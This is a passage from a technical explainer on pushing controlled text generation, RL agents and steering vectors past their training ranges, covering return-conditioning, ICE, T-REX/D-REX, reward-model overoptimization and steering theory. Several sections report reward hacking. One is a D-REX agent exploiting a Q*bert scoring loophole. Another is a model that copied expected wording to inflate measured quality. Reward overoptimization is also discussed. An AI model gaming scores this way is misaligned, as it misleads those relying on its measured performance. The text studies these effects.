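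Conditional training also works for agents that play games or control robots. The training data are records of past runs, with each step labeled with its return-to-go, the total reward from that point to the end of the run. The agent learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and this number. At test time, the user sets a target for the total reward, say 100. If the first action earns 3, the target for the rest of the run becomes 97.

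The records often contain no excellent runs, so users ask for more than the best recorded run achieved. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated walking, hopping and running robots. They compared RvS, a small ReLU network that takes the situation and the target together as one input, with Decision Transformer, which reads them as separate tokens in a sequence.

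When most of the recorded runs were poor, RvS's performance improved with the target up to a point near the best recorded return, then fell sharply. With better data, it did not fall this way. Decision Transformer's performance leveled off instead of dropping, with both good and poor data.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was stable because it could ignore the target it was given. A Transformer weights each token's influence on the next prediction, so it can give little weight to a strange target and still produce a reasonable action from the situation alone. To test this, they built DT-Concat, which joins each target to the situation in a single token. Its performance followed the target closely and fell quickly once the target left the training range. Since the rest of the network was unchanged, this is good evidence that the original's stability depended on its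 ability to ignore the target.

The paper doesn't explain why following a target unseen in training leads to such bad actions, but Xu and colleagues' result on ReLU networks suggests a plausible reason. If an action changes linearly as the target rises, the robot's leg pushes harder and harder until the robot falls over.

### Teaching the agent to be conservative

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The first, trajectory weighting, makes good runs more common in training. They sort the runs into 20 groups by return and sample each group with a probability proportional to

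f / (f + c) · e^(−(r* − r)/κ)

Here f is the group's share of the data, r is its average return and r* is the best return in the data. The first factor stops tiny groups from dominating. With c = 0.01, it is 0.91 for a group with 10% of the runs and 0.09 for a group with 0.1%. The second factor favors high returns. κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile, so this factor gives a group at the 90th percentile 37% of the weight it gives the best return.

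The second part is a conservative penalty. The researchers take the top 5% of runs and add a random amount to their returns, so that each run has a target at least as high as the best return in the data. They penalize the agent if its action under this inflated target differs from the recorded one. The library could do much the same by copying its replies rated 5 and labeling the copies 6, 7 and 8. The model would learn to respond to any high number with its best known behavior.

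In the tests, the models were always asked for an expert's return, even if the data contained nothing close to it. Over nine datasets, the remedy raised RvS's average score from 64.6 to 76.5 (18%) and Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9 (8%). More than 60% of the improvement for RvS came from two datasets for a running robot, where its scores rose from 16.2 and −0.4 to 42.2 and 40.4. So the remedy mostly prevented collapses. With weighting alone, performance still fell soon after the requested return passed the best recorded one.

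The drawback is that past the training range, a conservative agent does about the same thing for every target, so its results no longer match the number requested. This saturation is by design. Nguyen and colleagues consider it acceptable because they want an agent that doesn't get worse when the target is too high, even if it misses the target.

The penalty still allows some extrapolation. In the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, the researchers asked for five times the best return in the data. Plain RvS's performance collapsed, but with the remedy it achieved much higher returns than any run in the data. The penalty had a tenth of the weight used for the robots, which may have left the model freer to follow the target. In the robot tests, too strong a penalty hurt performance.

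One could instead cap every request at the highest level in the data, but this removes any chance of exceeding that level. The cap also may not be the best setting. RvS did best at 0.8 times the highest return on one walking-robot dataset and at exactly the highest return on two others, so someone would have to test each case.

Very high targets can also lead a model to copy behavior that succeeded only by luck. If a few gamblers in the records won a fortune, an agent trained on those records will gamble when asked for a fortune. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces this failure to a mismatch between what counts as success in the data and what the user wants. The paper finds that when the two match, imitating successful runs is a cautious way to improve, and its main fault is that it changes too little. Text ratings may have a milder version of the problem, since some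 replies get a 5 only because the rater was generous.

Researchers are still trying to make agents match the target return they are given. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal agent as one that contains a separate strategy for each target.

### Emotional tone in a current language model

*You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (Kim and Khalid, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2021 sentiment test. Kim and Khalid trained Llama 3.1 8B to write replies with a requested valence (how pleasant the tone is) and arousal (how energetic it is), each on a scale from −1 to 1. For every prompt and target, they sampled several replies from the original model and measured their tone with a separate scorer. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer replies closer to the target.

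Gain here is the slope of the achieved level against the requested one. A model that follows requests exactly has a gain of 1. The trained model's gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When asked for a valence of 1, it averaged about 0.19.

The correlation between requested and achieved valence was nevertheless 0.94. The model put the levels in the right order but kept them within a narrow range, so someone who looked only at the correlation would have judged it a success. A library model with the same fault would be only a little more polite when set to 5 than when set to 1, and a visitor might not notice the difference.

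The encoding of the number made almost no difference here, though it made a very large one in the 2021 study. When Kim and Khalid replaced the written target with learned vectors, the gain for valence was no higher than 0.21. They attribute the low gain to the sampled replies. On average, the most extreme reply to a prompt had a valence of only 0.22 in either direction and an arousal of 0.13. DPO trains only on the sampled replies, so the model never learned from one close to 1.

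The original training targets came from ordinary text and were mostly neutral, so they first spread the targets evenly between −1 and 1. This raised the gain for valence to 0.33. They then sampled more replies (16 per prompt) and made the sampling more random, which raised it to 0.40. The same changes gave a gain of 0.44 on another model, Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on ordinary targets got slightly worse for Llama but not for Qwen.

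This shows that the training range includes both the control levels and the behavior in the replies paired with them. With evenly spread targets, the number 1 occurred in training, but the replies paired with it were too mild for that label. Labeling examples with extreme levels is of limited use if the examples themselves are mild.

For arousal, the gain in Llama stayed at 0.14 on average and varied a lot between training runs, because even the more random sampling rarely produced excited replies. Some of that variation may be measurement error, since the scorer was much less accurate for arousal. Kim and Khalid changed the number of replies and the randomness together, so we can't tell which helped more. No human readers checked whether the replies felt more emotional.

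### Asking in words

Most users of current models have no trained control, so they write "slightly more formal" or "formality 7 out of 7" in the prompt and rely on what the model has already learned about such phrases.

Tabach (2026) tested ten words of increasing strength on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*. Given instructions to spend, for example, "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation, the model had to set the share of time that architects spend on it. The task doesn't involve writing style, but it has the advantage of a numerical output.

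The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave only 45%, and "dramatically" and "drastically" both gave 70%. When Tabach asked for an exact percentage, the model always set it correctly. So the model could set any value, but it lost the distinctions between the words when it turned them into numbers.

In another version, the prompt included the current share. When the share started close to zero, strong words raised it by about 40 percentage points more than weak ones. When it started at 75%, all ten words gave 80%. When it started at 89%, the weaker words still produced small increases, but the model did nothing in all 30 runs for each of "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", and in 29 of 30 for "dramatically". "Drastically" usually raised the share to about 91%, perhaps because the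 model read it as "as much as possible".

A stronger request can therefore produce a smaller change than a weaker one when the value is already near its limit. Tabach tested one model and did not compare it with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same. The smaller change may not occur with politeness, which has no fixed limit like 100%.

### Asking in numbers

Numbers in a prompt affect a model's activations. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a concept and an intensity from 1/4 to 4/4. In the later layers, the strength of the concept in the activations tended to rise with the number. *SAC* (2025) asks models for personality traits at five levels. Neither paper tested levels beyond its scale, such as 6 out of 4 or 7 out of 5.

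The text itself changes less than the requested level does. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, gave Qwen3-8B instructions such as "formality: 2/7" for 35 attributes. A language model then judged the outputs on the same scale from 1 to 7. Each one-point increase in the request raised the judged intensity by an average of 0.32 points. At that rate, raising the request from 1 to 7 would raise the judged intensity by about two points instead of six.

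They compared this with a slider that acts while the model writes. At each token, the system runs the model with and without an instruction such as "be formal" and compares the probabilities. It then computes

log p(x) = log p(x without) + λ · [log p(x with) − log p(x without)]

for every possible next token x, and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. At λ = 0 the instruction has no effect, and λ = 1 is an ordinary prompt. At λ = 3 the formula gives a weight of 3 to the version with the instruction and −2 to the version without it, which is extrapolation in Ord's sense. If the instruction makes "Dear" twice as likely, λ = 3 makes it eight times as likely, compared with tokens that the instruction doesn't affect. The method resembles raising the steering strength α, except that it changes the output probabilities instead of the activations.

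The slider's average slope was 0.61, almost twice that of the numeric prompt. With a different judge, the slopes were 0.58 for the slider and 0.31 for the prompt. But the comparison favored the slider, because its seven levels ran from λ = −10 to λ = 10. The lower levels suppressed the attribute, while "formality: 1/7" only tells the model to use little of it.

The effect also stopped growing by about λ = 3.33. The test used seven evenly spaced levels, and the three positive ones, levels 5, 6 and 7 (λ = 3.33, 6.67 and 10), produced similar results. Growth may have stopped even earlier, since the test included no values between 0 and 3.33. The researchers limited the final slider to values between 0 and 3. The judge rated only intensity, so its scores can't show whether the text was still coherent at λ = 10.

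The slider helped most with attributes that numeric prompts hardly affected. The slope for "tense" rose from 0.10 to 0.99, and for "anger" from 0.17 to 0.81. For five attributes, the slider did worse than the prompt. The slope for "friendly" fell from 0.34 to 0.10, for "agreeable" from 0.32 to 0.04 and for "generous" from 0.31 to −0.08, while "warmth" and "active" had smaller drops. The model may already be friendly by default. The instruction would then change its probabilities very little, and multiplying a small difference by 3 doesn't add much. Politeness is more like these attributes than like anger, so the library shouldn't rely on such a slider.

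### Saying "more" again

Users who don't get enough on the first try often ask again. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) studied 12-turn conversations in which the user kept asking for better ideas, mathematical reasoning or code. With vague requests such as "make it better", quality often leveled off or fell after a few turns. Requests for a specific change, such as more novelty, kept moving the output in that direction without large side effects.

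A request for a reply "more polite than this" is relative to the reply already on the screen and doesn't specify a level. Training examples ranked by politeness contain many steps from one reply to a more polite one, even if none of them starts at level 5.

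## Going further by repeated small edits or by maximizing a learned score

A model that has learned to make a text slightly more positive can apply that edit repeatedly to its own output. Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) call this Iterative Controlled Extrapolation (ICE) in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*. They assume that the change from one text to a slightly more positive one is similar all along the scale, even though very positive texts may look quite different from mildly positive ones. For example, adding "really" strengthens both a lukewarm review and a warm one.

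### Learning "slightly more"

The text experiment used Yelp reviews. Padmakumar and colleagues trained on ratings from 2 to 4 stars, then asked for reviews above 4.5 or below 1.5. They made the training pairs as follows:

- They trained a scorer on the 2- to 4-star reviews to predict a review's rating as a number.
- They hid some of the words in a review, and a second model filled the gaps, which produced a variant.
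- The scorer rated both versions, and the researchers kept the pair only if the ratings differed by less than 0.4.
- Each pair became two examples. If the versions score 3.1 and 3.4, the editor learns to turn the first into the second when it sees a tag for "increase", and the second into the first when it sees a tag for "decrease".

This produced 100,000 pairs without anyone having to compare two reviews. But the scorer determines the direction of every step, so the editor also learns the scorer's mistakes.

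The editor then revised each test review ten times. In the unguided version, it made its most likely edit each time. In the guided version, it proposed five edits each time, and the scorer picked the best.

The strongest competitor was GENhance, which Chan, Madani and colleagues designed for the same problem in *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (2021). It turns a review into a vector, raises one coordinate that stands for sentiment, and turns the result back into text. Another competitor received the target rating as a control value. The table shows how often the final review passed the target, averaged over both directions. The targets inside the range were 3.5 and 2.5.

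| Method | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| ICE, guided by the scorer | 92.1% | 61.0% |
| ICE, unguided | 94.7% | 37.6% |
| GENhance | 90.8% | 38.7% |
| Random edits, scorer picks the best | 66.3% | 32.4% |
| Target rating as a control value | 77.3% | 21.5% |

Guided ICE and GENhance score almost the same inside the training range but very differently outside it, so a test inside the range would not have shown the difference. The model with the control value did worst outside the range, as one would expect from the 2021 experiments on sentiment. But the comparison is a little unfair, because that model trained on the same small edits and then had to make a large one in a single step. Padmakumar and colleagues note that training on larger edits might have helped it.

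ICE's lead over GENhance also depends on the number of attempts. Both methods produced 50 candidates per review, but with 100, GENhance reached 55.0% outside the range and beat ICE on the 4.5-star target (67.0% against 63.8%).

A single random edit met the outer targets only 5.6% of the time, but ten rounds of random edits, with the scorer picking the best each time, raised this to 32.4%. So repetition and selection account for a good part of ICE's success, and the trained editor adds the rest. The scorer was much less useful in PPLM, a method that uses it to adjust each word as the model writes. PPLM succeeded less than 10% of the time outside the range.

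The judge in this test was another language model of the same design as the scorer, trained on examples of every rating from one to five stars. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that it may still have learned accidental patterns in the data. If the scorer learned the same patterns, edits that exploit them could lead both models to give wrong ratings.

The success rate also measures only sentiment. In one example, a review of a nail salon goes from "just okay" to "great" in six rounds. By the fifth, the customer's nails are dry "in under 15 minutes", a detail missing from the first version. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the editor can change a text's meaning, because some of its training pairs differ in meaning. After ten rounds of edits for courtesy, the library would have to check that the closing time hasn't changed.

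### Moving along a learned coordinate

GENhance learns its sentiment coordinate from ordered pairs, using a Bradley-Terry-type ranking loss. The rest of the vector stores the other information the decoder needs to rebuild the text. Raising the coordinate is much like adding a steering vector, except that training reserves this direction for sentiment from the start.

Chan and colleagues tested GENhance on film reviews with five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They removed every positive review, so the most positive of the 4,934 training examples were neutral. GENhance then generated 25,000 reviews and ranked them with its own encoder. A judge model classified 21.4% of the top 1,000 as strongly positive. An ordinary generator with a separate ranking model reached 11.4% without any push along a coordinate, so much of the gain here too comes from choosing the best of many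 attempts.

Human raters compared reviews written by GENhance with real, mildly positive ones. They found the real review more positive in 48% of pairs and the generated one more positive in 45%. They found the real review more fluent in 50% of pairs and the generated one more fluent in 34%. So the model had moved about one level past its training range, with some loss of quality.

Chan and colleagues then put 200 mildly positive reviews, just past the old limit, back into the training data. These made up less than 4% of the total, but the share of strongly positive outputs, one level further on, rose from 21.4% to 49.7%. The raters now found GENhance's reviews more positive than the mildly positive ones (63% against 26%) and equally fluent.

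Training the encoder to rank both human-written texts and GENhance's own rewrites also improved the results. Without its rewrites in training, only 9.3% of the top reviews were strongly positive in the test with no positive examples. A scorer trained without machine-written text is probably unreliable at ranking it.

### Where the scorer stops helping

ICE's experiments on proteins show more clearly how success declines with distance from the training range. The first aimed to make a more stable version of ACE2, a human protein. Stability was measured as the change in energy relative to the natural protein, which scores 0, and lower values are more stable. The training examples ranged from 10 down to −4. FoldX, a program that calculates the energy of a protein's structure, evaluated the results, so the evaluation shared no training data with the scorer.

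Guided ICE got below −2.5, which is inside the training range, in 97% of 10,000 attempts. It got below −5 in 36%, below −6 in 10% and below −7 in 2%. Without the scorer, it got below the last three thresholds in 6%, 2% and 0.2% of attempts. More rounds helped, with guided attempts getting below −5 only 0.1% of the time after two rounds and 4% after five.

The scorer's ratings stayed almost constant after round 7, near the edge of the training range, so a user could not tell from them whether the protein was still improving. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore ran a fixed ten rounds and call how to decide when to stop an open problem.

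The second protein was part of the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. The training examples all had a fitness below 0, and the search began from the natural protein, which had a fitness of 0. So the scorer had to work outside its training range from the first edit. Its correlation with true fitness was 0.82 on the training data and 0.34 on the held-out high range.

Guidance from such a weak scorer made little difference. ICE produced a protein fitter than the natural one in 18.8% of attempts without the scorer and 22.3% with it. Only 0.2% reached a fitness of 2, and the average result was −1.04, worse than the starting point. But about one attempt in five beat every example in the training data, as measured by a judge model trained on the full range. That rate may be enough for a laboratory that can test many candidates, but not for a library that sends each visitor one reply.

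Later work also applies a learned step repeatedly. *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains* (2025) describes an editor trained on selected steps from long chains of random edits and given the current score at each step. In some cases, its output scored better than anything in those chains. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that an image model trained with one correction per image produced its best images when it applied more than one, though repeated correction could also oversaturate the colors and change the picture abruptly.

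### Agents that beat their demonstrations

A scorer can also replace the editor by serving as the goal of an agent's training. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that learns from recordings of poor to mediocre play, ranked from worst to best. A network learns to assign a reward to each moment of a recording so that better-ranked recordings have higher totals. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then produces an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible. T-REX does not use the recorded actions, unlike return-conditioned agents, which copy them.

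The method assumes that the ranking is roughly right and that the differences between bad and mediocre play also distinguish mediocre play from good. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings from partly trained agents, which they cut into 6,000 pairs of short clips. They hid the on-screen score so that the network couldn't read it.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which does not need ranked recordings. It trains an agent to imitate the recordings, then replaces a growing share of the agent's actions with random ones. More randomness should make the play worse, so D-REX ranks play with less noise higher. This requires only that the original recordings are better than random play.

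The two methods used different recordings, so each result belongs next to its own best demonstration. All are the best of three training runs.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: agent | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
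| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games, and its average gain across those games was 39%, excluding Q*bert but including a large loss on Pong. It also beat the best demonstration on both simulated robots, by 77% and 418%.

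These gains may come in large part from how the score adds up over time. In the Atari experiments, T-REX maps the reward for each moment into a fixed interval, so an agent raises its total mainly by reaching good moments more often. A Breakout agent that keeps the ball in play longer gets a record total, even though each moment looks familiar. This is closer to writing a longer sentence than to writing a more positive one. In every game except Pong, though, D-REX outscored an agent that received the same reward at every step, so it learned more than how to stay alive.

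Brown and colleagues also checked T-REX's learned reward on recordings better than any in training. It tracked the true score well in five games and less well in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. In Pong, it gave high scores to long games that neither side clearly won. It also tracked the true score less well on a simulated four-legged robot, where the agent did worse than the best demonstration in one of two tests.

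Q*bert is the odd case because both agents got very high scores despite the poor match in T-REX. The T-REX agent found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The D-REX agent used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both results count as successes because the researchers measured success by the game's score, though someone who wanted skillful play might disagree.

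Crowd workers' rankings of the recordings agreed with the true order on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX agents trained on these rankings still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

The D-REX paper gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator's average:

J* − J_D > δ + 2E / (1 − γ)

J* is the best possible total reward and J_D is the demonstrator's average. E is the learned reward's largest error in any situation, δ measures how far the new agent's behavior is from the best behavior, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, an E of 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side.

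A weak demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a strong one. If the library's best replies are already about as courteous as a reply can be, the left-hand side is close to zero and the guarantee is useless. We can't confirm from the demonstrations that the condition holds, because E also covers situations that no demonstration contains.

### Asking an agent for more of a trait

Beating a demonstration means doing better at one overall goal. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) instead let users ask for more or less of a particular trait, such as softer steps from a household robot at night. They tested nine traits in four simulated settings: a walking robot, a robot arm, a car changing lanes and a snake.

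The first method trains a scorer for each trait on ranked clips, then trains a reward function that takes target scores as inputs and gives the most reward to behavior that matches them. When the user asks for "softer", the system raises the target, shows a new clip, and uses the user's responses to narrow down the right value. The second method resembles ICE. It learns what a small but noticeable change looks like and makes one such change per request.

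About 200 labeled clips were enough to train either method on two traits. The first method reached 85% to 100% of its targets, depending on the setting, after an average of three or four requests. The second was less reliable, reaching 55% to 95%. A standard method that asks users to choose between pairs of clips needed 85 to 162 choices when it succeeded.

Both methods had more trouble near the ends of the range. In one case, raising the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 did not produce a longer step, and the search got stuck. With the second method, the behavior sometimes saturated, meaning that the method returned the same behavior again, for example when a user wanted softer movement from a robot that was taking large steps.

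Guan and colleagues traced the first method's failures to the reward function, which could not turn an extreme target into matching behavior. The scorer still ranked clips correctly at both extremes, so an accurate scorer is not always enough. They find this difference unsurprising, because the scorer has to learn one order per trait, while the reward function has to learn a different order for every possible target. The tests also stayed roughly within the range of the data, which made the scorer's task easier than in the AAV experiment.

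### When the score rises and the goal falls

Companies train language models in a similar way, to get high scores from a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a reply. Beyond some point the replies get worse while the score continues to rise, a problem called reward overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how maximizing a learned score affects the true score. They used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller scorers on these labels, optimized a language model against each one, and tracked how the large scorer rated the results.

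They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the scorer picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model's weights change. To measure how far the model had moved, they used the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes its own outputs than the original model did. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R followed these curves:

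best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β the eventual loss, and both depend on the scorer and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and corresponds to picking the best of about 147 replies. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

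Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The learned score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so a dose-response curve drawn with the scorer itself would have shown growth throughout.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in the true score comes mostly from replies unlike those in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the scorer may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping, as with the library reply that thanks the visitor four times. Random error in the scorer can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are both normally distributed. Then, on average, the true score still rises with the learned score, though by less (half as much if the true score and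 noise vary equally).

Larger scorers and more comparisons raised the peak true score and reduced the decline after it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Many engineers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but here it only did what stopping earlier would have done. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the scorer along the way should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the true score, where β is a constant, so each extra round helps less.

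Training without a separate scorer, as in DPO, doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. Smaller models extrapolated simple features such as length more strongly than larger ones, and correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization.

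According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true score can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the scorer's errors relate to the outputs that optimization favors. A scorer that rates every reply one point too high does no harm, because the replies keep the same ranking. The paper also describes a prompt change that raised the measured quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the model had only copied the expected wording and its precision at finding defects had not improved.

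### How much optimization a scorer can support

More recent scorers are language models that can reason before giving a rating. They do better on accuracy tests, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once another model trains against them. So a scorer's accuracy on ordinary replies is a poor guide to how reliable it will remain when a model is optimized against it.

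Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far one should optimize with a given number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the possible gain in true score is at most roughly

σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true scores among replies, and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is much smaller than log(pM), some of the possible improvement remains unused. If it is larger, further optimization adds nothing and risks making the replies worse.

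Because of the logarithm, increasing the useful distance K takes many more comparisons. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons support a K of about 7 and a million support about 14, so doubling K requires squaring the number of comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter scorer as the true goal and trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest scorer, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The growth was about as slow when a third of the labels were wrong. The experiments covered selection among a fixed model's replies, and Aouad and colleagues leave human raters and retraining to future work.

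Their mathematical model also leaves out extrapolation. It assumes that each reply's quality is independent of the others', so a reply that appears in no comparison has only average expected quality. A real scorer can do better if quality follows a pattern that continues past the examples, as it seemed to in Breakout, or worse if it gives its highest ratings to unfamiliar replies that are bad.

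## What theory predicts as a steering vector is scaled up

Steering a model more strongly changes only the strength α, not the steering vector itself, which makes steering simple enough to analyze mathematically. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how the probability of each possible next token in a simplified language model changes as α rises. They extended the analysis to real transformers for very large α.

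### A language model without layers

The simplified model divides the vocabulary into groups of equal size, each of which is a concept. One example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. The context, or text so far, contains tokens from only one group, but the next token can come from any group. Each token has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all other contexts. For instance, a lowercase "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

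The model stores a vector h for every context and multiplies it by a table of weights to get a score for each token. It has no layers or attention. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. This is realistic for such simple data. When they trained a model of this type, its loss was 1.3318, and the lowest possible was 1.3317.

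Since the scores are a linear function of h, adding αv to h adds α times a fixed amount to each token's score. The fixed amount for a token z is its log-odds, M(z):

M(z) = (average log-probability of z after texts with the concept) − (average log-probability of z after texts without it)

If "ecstatic" is typically 7.4 times as likely after joyful texts as after the others, its M is 2, because e² is about 7.4. A token equally likely after both has an M of 0. In the simplified model, every token in the target concept has a positive M, and every other token has an M of zero or less. Which tokens get a negative M depends on the texts without the concept. If the library contrasts polite replies only with rude ones, rude words get a negative M, while words about opening hours stay at 0.

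Raising a token's score by αM multiplies its probability by e^(αM), before the model rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1:

p(z at strength α) = p(z at 0) · e^(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a slider for prompts that uses almost the same formula. Their slider compares the current text's probabilities with and without an instruction, while M is an average over example texts.

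Under the formula, if the prompt is typical of the texts without the concept, steering at α = 1 gives the next-token probabilities typical of the texts with it. A higher α exaggerates the difference between the two groups beyond what the examples show. The model treats all texts in a group as behaving alike, so α = 1 is the edge of the training range. Real polite replies vary, so in practice the edge is less sharp.

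### Single words rise and fall

Suppose a model steered toward joy has only three possible next words. "Pleasant" has a probability of 0.30 and an M of 1, "ecstatic" has 0.01 and 2, and "table" has 0.69 and −1. These numbers are invented, and the formula gives the rest:

| α | "pleasant" | "ecstatic" | "table" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
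| 2 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The probability of "pleasant" peaks at about 0.79 near α = 1.6 and then declines, even though the word is joyful and the user keeps asking for more joy. "Ecstatic" starts out very unlikely but overtakes "pleasant" at α = 3.4.

As α rises, each probability changes at the rate

p(z) · (M(z) − average M),

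where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token therefore gains as long as its M is above the average. But steering shifts probability toward tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising. In the example it starts at −0.37, passes 1 near α = 1.6 and approaches 2. Once it passes a token's own M, that token starts to lose. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout. All others rise, peak and fall, though some have their peak at a negative α and so only decline as the user steers toward the concept.

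Tokens outside the concept always peak at a lower α than tokens in it. So over some range of strengths, unrelated words are already becoming less likely, but probability has not yet concentrated on one or two of the concept's words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest this range is the "sweet spot" for steering. Its position depends on the prompt. If the prompt is already cheerful, the average M starts higher, and mildly joyful words peak at a lower α. A single α for all prompts will therefore be too weak for some and too strong for others.

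### The concept's total follows an S-curve

The last column of the table rises quickly and then flattens near 1. This shape follows from the concept's odds, which are the total probability of its words divided by the probability of everything else. The logarithm of these odds grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. That difference is always positive, so the total probability always rises. If the difference were constant, the total would follow the logistic function σ exactly. In the example the difference grows from 2.03 to nearly 3 as "ecstatic" displaces "pleasant", which makes the curve slightly steeper than a logistic one.

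From α = 3 to α = 5, the total barely changes, but the share of "ecstatic" doubles. A judge who checks only whether the output is joyful would conclude that the effect had leveled off, although the output is narrowing to a single word.

If a concept's words all have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, the concept's probability falls steadily as α increases. If its words include neither the highest nor the lowest M, its probability approaches zero at both very large positive and very large negative α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this second case as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula and proof give a probability of zero.

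Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, arrive at an S-curve from a different starting point. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, that it should show a trait or that it shouldn't. Examples in the prompt count as evidence, and steering changes the odds that the model starts from. With N examples in the prompt, the log-odds of the trait are

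b + aα + g·N^k

where b, a, g and k are fitted constants and k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the last. They fitted this to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes-or-no questions about five traits, including narcissism and psychopathy. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Because the terms add up, a prompt with many examples of a trait needs less steering to bring it out. The change can also be sudden, because a small increase in α can have a large effect when the probability is near 0.50 and almost none when it is near 1. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

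However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the curve only where the trait kept increasing with α, which was from −3 to 3 for three of the traits and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Outside those ranges the trait no longer increased steadily, so their results support an S-curve only within them and don't rule out a decline at larger strengths. They also tested only traits that are either present or absent.

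*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports an even closer fit. In 468 tests of steering a model's time horizon, logistic curves explained a median of 99.999% of the variation. But the researchers measured the effect with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, rather than in generated text. Most such probes are themselves logistic functions, so a logistic curve is roughly what one would expect, and the close fit is weak evidence about what the model would write.

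### Any steering has a cost

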